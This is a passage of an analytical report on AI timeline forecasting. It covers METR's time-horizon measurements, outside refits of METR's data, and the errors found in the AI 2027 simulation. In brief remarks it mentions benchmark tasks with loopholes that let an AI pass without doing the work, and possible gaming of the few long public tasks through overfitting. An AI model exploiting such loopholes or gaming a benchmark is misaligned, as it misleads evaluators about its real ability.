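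| Estimate | Performance measure | Gain per year | Range | Waiting time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Easy test questions, small runs | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) | 7.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | – | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, published results | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) | 5.5 |
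| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%) | 5.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 6× | 2–50× (95%) | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 3.7 |

Patel and Han's 1.57 is the latest measurement, but a timeline model needs a rate for frontier systems that includes post-training. The latest such figure is Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold, whose range implies a waiting time of 2.6 to 6.3 years. The estimate is a personal judgement, and Ho admits it might change from one day to the next.

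Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three that all put the halving time at six to eight months. Two concern the compute used to train a system, and the third the compute used to run it.

Effective compute has a problem that a better rate would not fix. It multiplies physical compute by a single efficiency factor, which assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every scale. A referee of Davidson's report had already doubted this assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as mistaken and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough training compute to use them. If that alternative is even partly right, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of physical compute. A model that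 slows only the growth of physical compute would then give dates that are too early.

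## METR's time horizon data: a public dataset that others refitted

Compute-based models need a training requirement that nobody can measure, while METR's time horizon gives forecasters something measurable to extrapolate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, whose timeline models use the trend, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR has also published enough data for outsiders to refit the horizons. These outside reanalyses mostly support a short doubling time but leave a lot of doubt about how long any one AI's horizon is.

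### From timed tasks to a trend line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the time taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, METR calls it a two-hour task. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length.

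METR then runs each AI on each task six to eight times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

Suppose an AI has an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a four-hour task, t / h is one third and the formula gives a 66% chance of success. On a 12-hour task it gives 50%. To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for t:

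t = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 12 × 0.099 = 1.2 hours

So an AI with a 12-hour horizon still fails one time in five on tasks that take a person 71 minutes.

Most of this variation is between tasks, not between attempts at the same task. Of the tasks in the range of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. At the time, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

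To estimate the trend, METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line through the AIs that set a record when they came out. The line's slope gives the doubling time.

### What outsiders can check

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a web page that the group updates with new results. It links to the analysis code and raw data, and has a dated log of additions and corrections. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, redrew METR's chart from the public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used a variant of the curve that METR had also tried.

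The tasks themselves are mostly private. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 version, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of long machine learning research problems. If it published the rest, AI developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and their systems' scores would rise without any gain in ability.

Outsiders can therefore refit the curve, but they cannot time more people on the tasks, run an AI that METR skipped, or inspect the scoring programs. When METR revised the suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, or a loophole that let an AI pass without doing the work. Almost a third of the tasks therefore had problems that outsiders could not have found in the published results.

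### Version 1.1 and a corrected error

METR (2026) reported that version 1.1 added 73 tasks, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR retested 14 of the 33 AIs from the first version.

The table gives the doubling times. Its last two columns convert them into the time needed to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, which requires 7.4 doublings.

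| AIs included in the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 (days) | Doubling time, version 1.1 (days) | Months to month-long tasks, version 1.0 | Months to month-long tasks, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 | 197 | 48 | 48 |
| Released since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 40 | 32 |
| Released since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 26 | 21 |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old results for AIs from before 2023. METR still describes this doubling time as seven months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half. In the second row, the doubling time fell by about 20%, from 165 days to 131. This means that the growth rate rose by 26%, although METR describes progress as 20% more rapid.

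The trend became steeper because horizons fell for older AIs and rose for newer ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who switched to the new estimates would therefore have got an earlier date even if no AI had improved.

METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, the switch lowered o3's time horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Both shifts are well within METR's confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the difference between versions to changes in the tasks.

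On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program was supposed to find the values of h and β that made the results most probable, but it also penalised large values of β. This made every curve a little too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest AIs. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the reported horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

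### Other curves through the same results

After the correction, METR (2026) published a research note by Alexander Barry on how much its other modelling choices mattered. Barry tried eleven alternative curves, including one that Gus Hamilton had already fitted to the data, which treats failure at a task like death in a patient survival study. For recent AIs, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results fell within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

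Because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

A simpler curve that gives every AI the same β best predicted the tasks left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian used it as their baseline. METR's curves assume that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of that relationship, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

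They found that the relationship is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For an AI, a 30-minute task in the suite is only slightly harder than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The new model predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

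Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on the suite without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

Forecasters still need task lengths in minutes, because the milestone is usually a task length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow the same straight line. If there is another flat stretch between task lengths of a week and a year, AI systems could cross it quickly, but a steep stretch could take them years.

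### A handful of long tasks

Few of the tasks are long, so a developer could gain a lot by doing well on those few. In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, shash42 warned that an AI could raise its horizon by getting the long RE-Bench tasks right "by luck or overfitting".

Barry's note tests this. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three tasks that its predecessor had often or always failed.

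When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks are also optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. For most other AIs, removing the public tasks changes the horizon by 5 to 10%. Barry concluded that the result was probably legitimate and showed how noisy the measure is. That seems right, but the measure is noisy enough that one AI's record should carry little weight.

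### How long the tasks take people

The fitted curve treats each task's length as exact. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size probably inflate the highest horizons, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated.

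To gauge the effect, Barry added more random error to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that correcting for the errors would lower METR's figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%. Barry warned against relying on these numbers, since adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects both the horizons and the doubling times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. Counting those failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR suspects its horizons are instead too high, because the people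 it pays know less about a task's background than someone doing similar work in their own job, and so take longer.

An error that affects every horizon equally has a limited effect on a forecast. It shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the date moves by a fixed number of doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the changes above are worth:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in a forecast date |
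|---|---|---|
| Correcting the fitting mistake (METR, Opus 4.6) | 14.5 to 12 hours | 1 month later |
| Using another reasonable curve (METR, recent AIs) | Up to 35% lower | Up to 3 months later |
| Leaving out public tasks (METR, Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Adjusting for errors in task length (METR, Opus 4.6) | 25–40% lower | 2 to 3 months later |
| Counting failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% higher | About 2 months earlier |
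| Systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times higher or lower | 5 months either way |

The exception would be an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the longest tasks are longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons have been growing faster than the trend shows. The public data are not enough to test this, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed.

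### Exponential or faster

Kwa and colleagues compared three curves for how the time horizon grows: a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which is superexponential and reaches infinity on a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two, but the comparison covered only AIs released up to March 2025.

In version 1.1, the doubling time is 197 days for the whole period but 89 days for AIs released since 2024, so growth has clearly sped up. That is consistent with superexponential growth, but also with a single change of pace around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth. Jonas Moss argued in a LessWrong post in February 2026 that METR's data are not enough to tell which of the possible trajectories is right.

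Lewis (2026) raised a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A forecaster needs such units to say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one release was a bigger step than another. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a concrete example. Frontier horizons passed through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so a forecaster who looks for acceleration in those years may be measuring a quirk of the task suite. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself, which they treat as an observed pattern that their model neither assumes nor explains.

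### Horizons of a working week

By spring 2026, the tasks in version 1.1 were almost too short to measure the best AIs. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and then stopped adding results. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent AIs without a measurement.

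METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information and gives a horizon of about a working week for recent AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a month after about two more doublings, or seven months.

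A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, somewhat longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for AIs released since 2024. This doesn't support the idea that doubling times are still getting shorter, though the new tasks make the two figures hard to compare.

Longer tasks extend the range of the measure but make it harder to check. Paying several experts to spend a week or a month on each task is expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates, which its own analysis found to be less accurate than timed attempts.

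Long projects also tend to involve decisions that a program cannot grade. The November update includes some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

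In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. METR had not measured all the AIs, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's.

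Some of that gap may come from differences in how the companies define and time a task. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that AI systems do worse on messier ones. But a 33-fold gap is five doublings, which at 131 days each would delay a forecast by 22 months, far more than any of the statistical corrections. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and dividing METR's horizons by a fixed number will not correct for it.

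## The AI 2027 simulation (2025): outsiders read the code

The best-known forecast built on METR's trend accompanied AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. One supplement explains why the authors thought 2027 was plausible and links to a simulation that anyone can download. Two outsiders read the code, and the corrections that followed moved one of the median dates by 27 months.

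### Two methods and their inputs

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task in AI research. The company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers with 5% of its computing budget, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, an outside group, added their own estimates.

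The first method, time horizon extension, starts from 15 minutes, the length of the longest tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time. The horizon doubles about every 4.5 months at first and grows until it reaches the length that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic set that length at 1.5 months of work. Lifland set it at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, because he thought METR's tasks lacked many of the difficulties of real projects. In 45% of Lifland's runs, the growth is exponential. In another 45% it is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and in the remaining 10% each doubling takes 10% longer. The program adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems internally than those METR had tested.

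The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. Each forecaster estimates when AI will match the best human on it, then adds the time needed to cross seven further gaps, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and FutureSearch's to about 75. Lifland trusted this method more than the first.

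Both methods assume that AI speeds up AI research. The program measures the remaining progress in months at the 2024 pace, then simulates one day at a time, adding more progress per day as AI improves.

Most inputs are ranges, which the program samples in a Monte Carlo simulation. It treats each range as the middle 80% of a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right and has its median at the geometric mean of the range's endpoints.

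| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The group chose the year in the scenario's title before building this simulation. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027 was roughly the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing in 2024. By the time the simulation existed, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the group's reasoning.

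### Infinity after 45 months

In the superexponential runs, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is:

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however large n becomes. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2029, even before the program adds any speedup from AI research. This limit does not depend on the starting horizon. The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement, or 20,000 working hours, from three starting points.

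| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

Peter Johnson, who examined the program soon after its release, noticed this from the outputs. He changed the starting horizon, going as low as 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely year stayed around 2027 or 2028. The medians moved from 2027 to 2035, and Lifland at first thought this was a large enough change. Lifland then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. Johnson's broader complaint was that the superexponential runs, which made up 40–45% of the total, largely determined the median by themselves. Readers could learn about these runs only from a table in the write-up and a short passage in the scenario's notes.

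The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, defends the curve but not this way of using it. It argues that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, if the horizon started at one second, the first doubling would take 12.7 months and the horizon would reach infinity after 127 months instead of 45. This is a sensible reading of the assumption, but the program did not make the adjustment itself, so a user who changed only the starting horizon got a nonsensical answer.

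### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a much longer critique, based on about 300 lines of code. Lifland had checked a draft for factual errors.

titotal objected that the program gave no uncertainty to either the starting horizon or the 10% reduction. The first omission matters little. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which costs 4.5 months in the exponential case and less than one in the superexponential case. The second matters more. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, reaching ten years takes 51 months instead of 37, and if it takes 15% less, 28 months. Lifland told AXRP that he had set this number crudely because it seemed "roughly reasonable". When he later gave it a range, his median moved by only a month, but a median can stay put while the spread around it gets much wider.

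titotal also suspected that the program took its starting date from the computer's clock. If so, somebody who ran it a few weeks later would have got slightly different dates from the same inputs.

The costliest error was in the research speedup. The forecasters assumed that AI made software research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 8.5 times. The program has to fill in the values between. Lifland meant it to interpolate only the part above 1, but it interpolated the whole number. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give:

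intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

titotal found the symptom by running the equation backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The equation also put the speedup for 2022 below 1, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down that year. titotal took this as a sign that the equation was unjustified, and the authors recognised it as a coding mistake.

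The authors report that fixing this bug alone moves the median of the first method nine months later. A rough calculation gives a similar shift. Lifland's median requirement was about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with half of progress coming from software and so subject to the speedup. The simulation makes that much progress in about 31 calendar months as coded and would take about 39 as intended.

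The fix also changed the backcast of the time horizon. With the bug, the superexponential curve fitted METR's past data poorly and the exponential one fitted fairly well. After the fix, the superexponential curve fits well and the exponential one misses the earliest systems. The authors say the good fit owes a lot to luck, because they had not run a backcast before publishing. They say they would have found the bug if they had.

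### A fit that the simulation never used

The write-up of the second method fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts that AI will reach the target score of 1.5 in 2026. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling, which the authors guessed to be about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve levelled off close to the scores AI had already reached and never reached 1.5. The authors had reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values well above the target.

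None of this affected the forecast, because the simulation does not use the fitted curve. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates for reaching 1.5. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

titotal at first wrongly wrote that the authors had left these dates out of the write-up, and called the omission a falsehood. The dates were in a table, and they appear in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the Alignment Forum copy of the April text. titotal withdrew the charge and apologised, but still thought readers would assume that the simulation used the fitted curve. The authors have since added that the dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the fit. They also conceded that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose, and blamed time pressure.

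The next stage of this method had a related problem. After AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, the program uses a median doubling time of three months instead of 4.5, partly because growth might have been superexponential until then. It applies the shorter time to every run, including those that are supposed to be exponential. The authors agreed that this was not ideal but thought it made little difference to the dates.

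### The publicised graph

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a steepening curve drawn through METR's results. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, although the simulation used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the simulation had not produced the curve. He had drawn a simplified version that reached a superhuman coder at roughly the scenario's date, and had run out of time to replace it with a curve from the simulation.

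The curve did not match its caption either. titotal pointed out that the plotted horizon took about 18 months to double from 8 seconds to 16, but about 12 months to double again, a drop of a third. Months later the authors traced the error to their plotting code, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

By then, people involved in the project had used the graph as evidence. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* had explained how the forecast used time horizons. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's final text, was pleased that new METR results soon fell on the faster curve. Kokotajlo called the results consistent with the superexponential prediction but added that it was "way too early to call".

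The authors reply that typical runs of the real model rose more slowly during 2025, so the same results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines. They may be right, but they concede that the results mostly concern how fast horizons are doubling, not whether the doublings are getting shorter. Because the simulation did not produce the curve, results that match the curve do not test the model.

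### What the corrections were worth

Johnson's criticisms affected the dates more than titotal's did. The original program assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast. This ignores diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Johnson objected that the program did not connect the growing research effort to the supply of labour or chips. He also thought the authors were counting one piece of evidence twice. They cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but their model also had AI already speeding up research, which could explain the acceleration.

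In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each one on Lifland's medians:

| Change | Time horizon extension (months) | Benchmarks and gaps (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth can begin later in a run | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
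| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in labour | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | +1 | +1 |
| All May changes together | +18 | +15 |

The rows do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate batch of 5,000 random runs. Together, the changes moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030. Fixing the bug that titotal exposed moved the first method's median to November 2029. The first method's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

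Two thirds of the 27 months therefore came from the May revision and one third from the bug titotal found. Most of the shift came from correcting two mistakes in the April model, the bug and the missing diminishing returns, which by the authors' estimates account for some 22 months. Little of it came from new information about AI.

The corrected date is close to Lifland's overall median of 2030, which he published in April alongside the faulty results. He set that median later than his models' estimates because he expected the factors the models left out to cause delay. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the simulation in December, puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original did.

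The AI Futures Project had advertised payments for people who found errors, and gave Johnson and titotal $500 each.

### The case for superexponential growth

The forecasters acknowledged the bug but disagreed with titotal that the model was bad. Their main disagreement is over superexponential growth. They now think they should have given it a probability above 45%, even though their overall forecasts have moved later.

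In April, a footnote had weakly defended the assumption of superexponential growth. It argued that companies were releasing new systems sooner after training than before, and that allowing for this would make growth look more superexponential. But titotal showed that the effect probably goes the other way. If older systems were released seven months after training and newer ones after one month, the release dates are closer together than the training dates, so progress looks faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument.

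They now rely on two other arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The second is that an AI that can do 1,000-year tasks has already mostly mastered the skills that long projects need, such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Going on to 2,000-year tasks should therefore be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

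titotal doubted that horizons would ever become infinite. The April write-up had doubted it too, since METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. The authors answer that the length of a task is just the time a person needs for it. On that definition, an infinite horizon requires only that the AI can do whatever people can do, at a high enough success rate and within a similar budget of time and compute.

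Even if that is right, it leaves open when the acceleration starts and how strong it is. Growth could stay nearly exponential until AI is close to surpassing people everywhere. The authors think such a sudden change is unlikely, but Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin only with tasks of weeks to months. He estimated the difficulty of various doublings without first checking what his estimates implied. They implied a 7% reduction per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. The April program applied 10% from 15 minutes upwards.

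METR's data are not enough to determine which growth curve is right. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched the past about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months in that year. titotal then drew six curves based on different plausible stories, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. The AI 2027 authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

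### Whether to publish a rough model

titotal had nothing against rough models as an exercise, but objected to attaching one to a dramatic story, promoting it widely and letting people base life decisions on it. The authors reply that people cannot avoid such decisions. Somebody choosing whether to start law school is relying on some view of when AI will arrive, even if they refuse to put a number on it. The alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and they think intuition plus a model is better. They also say that publishing lets others check their reasoning and improve on it, which is what happened here.

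They have since added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The notice would have been useful in April, when a casual reader could easily have mistaken the graphs and simulation for a straightforward extrapolation of data.

The authors also call corrections of this size normal. Their example is the shift in Davidson's model from about 2040 to about 2030, which they describe as fixing an error. The comparison is loose because Croxton's earlier date came from new inputs, not a bug fix.

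### What the earlier readers missed

The AI Futures Project said that hundreds of people had reviewed AI 2027 before release, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Nobody appears to have said how many of them, if any, looked at the simulation. People who receive a long scenario with five technical supplements will probably comment on the story rather than the simulation.

To find the interpolation bug, titotal had to run the program's equation on years for which people already had estimates. Reading the write-up more carefully would not have exposed it. The write-up contained almost no equations and said only that the rate of progress rises "exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate", which fits both the intended formula and the faulty one. Even a reviewer who compared the text with the code line by line could have missed the bug. A reviewer who was given the code and asked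 to try it could have run the same test before release.

By contrast, the plotting code for the publicised graph was not in the public repository, so titotal could see that the curve did not match its caption but could not find out why. The authors found the bug themselves months later.

Public code was less help in checking the inputs set by judgment. In December 2025 Lifland noted a mistake in how he had estimated the time needed to make a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough. He had used a median of 6.9 months, and the corrected reasoning gives about 9 months from one set of data and 22 from another. The program had used the number he gave it, so no test of the code would have revealed the mistake.

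People with different views are better placed to challenge numbers like that. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* accepts the RE-Bench date as a rough starting point but argues that the remaining gaps could take much longer to cross. FutureSearch's median for the second method was 2032, three to four years after Lifland's December 2028. That difference in judgement is larger than the effect of all the corrections to the first method.

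Outsiders are also willing to do only so much checking. titotal worked on the critique in spare time and had written most of it before noticing that Lifland had posted the May version without announcing it. The new version added equations for labour and accumulated research, most of which were not yet explained in the write-up. titotal decided not to go through them until Lifland had documented them.

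## The AI Futures Model (2025–2026) and an eight-parameter alternative

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its faulty simulation with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters and a website where anyone can change them. Six weeks later Thomas Kwa of METR published a version with eight parameters. Both models put the automation of AI research or coding in the early 2030s. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, mainly because of a report whose most informative evidence is not public.

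### From coding to superintelligence

The model's first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is less demanding than the earlier superhuman coder, which also had to be very fast and cheap to run. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company will ever face this choice, so two forecasters could disagree about whether AI had reached the milestone. Eli Lifland accepted the criticism but said the alternatives he had considered were worse.

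The December version extrapolates METR's time horizon to a length the user chooses and takes the effective compute reached at that point as the requirement for an automated coder. As effective compute grows toward that level, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105%, so the share reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. More coding speeds up research by only a limited amount, because researchers also need compute for experiments and each extra coder working in parallel adds less.

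The next stage automates what the team calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In Lifland's version, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher, and AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete.

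From there the model simulates the path to superintelligence. The pace depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without extra compute. That happened in 38% of Lifland's simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving.

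### What the website lets outsiders check

The website has an interactive diagram, a written explanation with equations and a page of sensitivity results. It can also save a set of parameters as a link, so a reader can open the exact settings behind a published date. The simulation runs in Python on a remote server and returns results in about a second.

Kwa still found the model hard to follow. The equations were hidden in drop-down sections, he could not find them all in one place, and there was no list of variables. He had an AI write a summary, but it left some terms undefined. He felt he had a decent understanding only after talking to the developers at their office for about an hour, which most readers cannot arrange to do. He then published his own summary.

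The website did help with another of his questions. He noticed that when he made each doubling of the time horizon harder, the period from automated coder to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four, even though the time horizon was supposed to matter only before the automated coder. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, delayed the automated coder to around the start of 2040 in two different ways, and both gave a period of about four years and two months. He concluded that the delay itself was probably the main cause, because compute grows more slowly by then.

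### Why the dates moved three to five years later

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The main method in the April 2025 simulation gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The developers attribute the larger gap, about five years, to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
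| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from new evidence that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied. The rest came from changes to the model's structure or the team's judgement.

The comparison also starts from the uncorrected April program. The corrected version had a median of November 2029, only about two years earlier than the new model's date, although the new date comes from a single run rather than a median over many.

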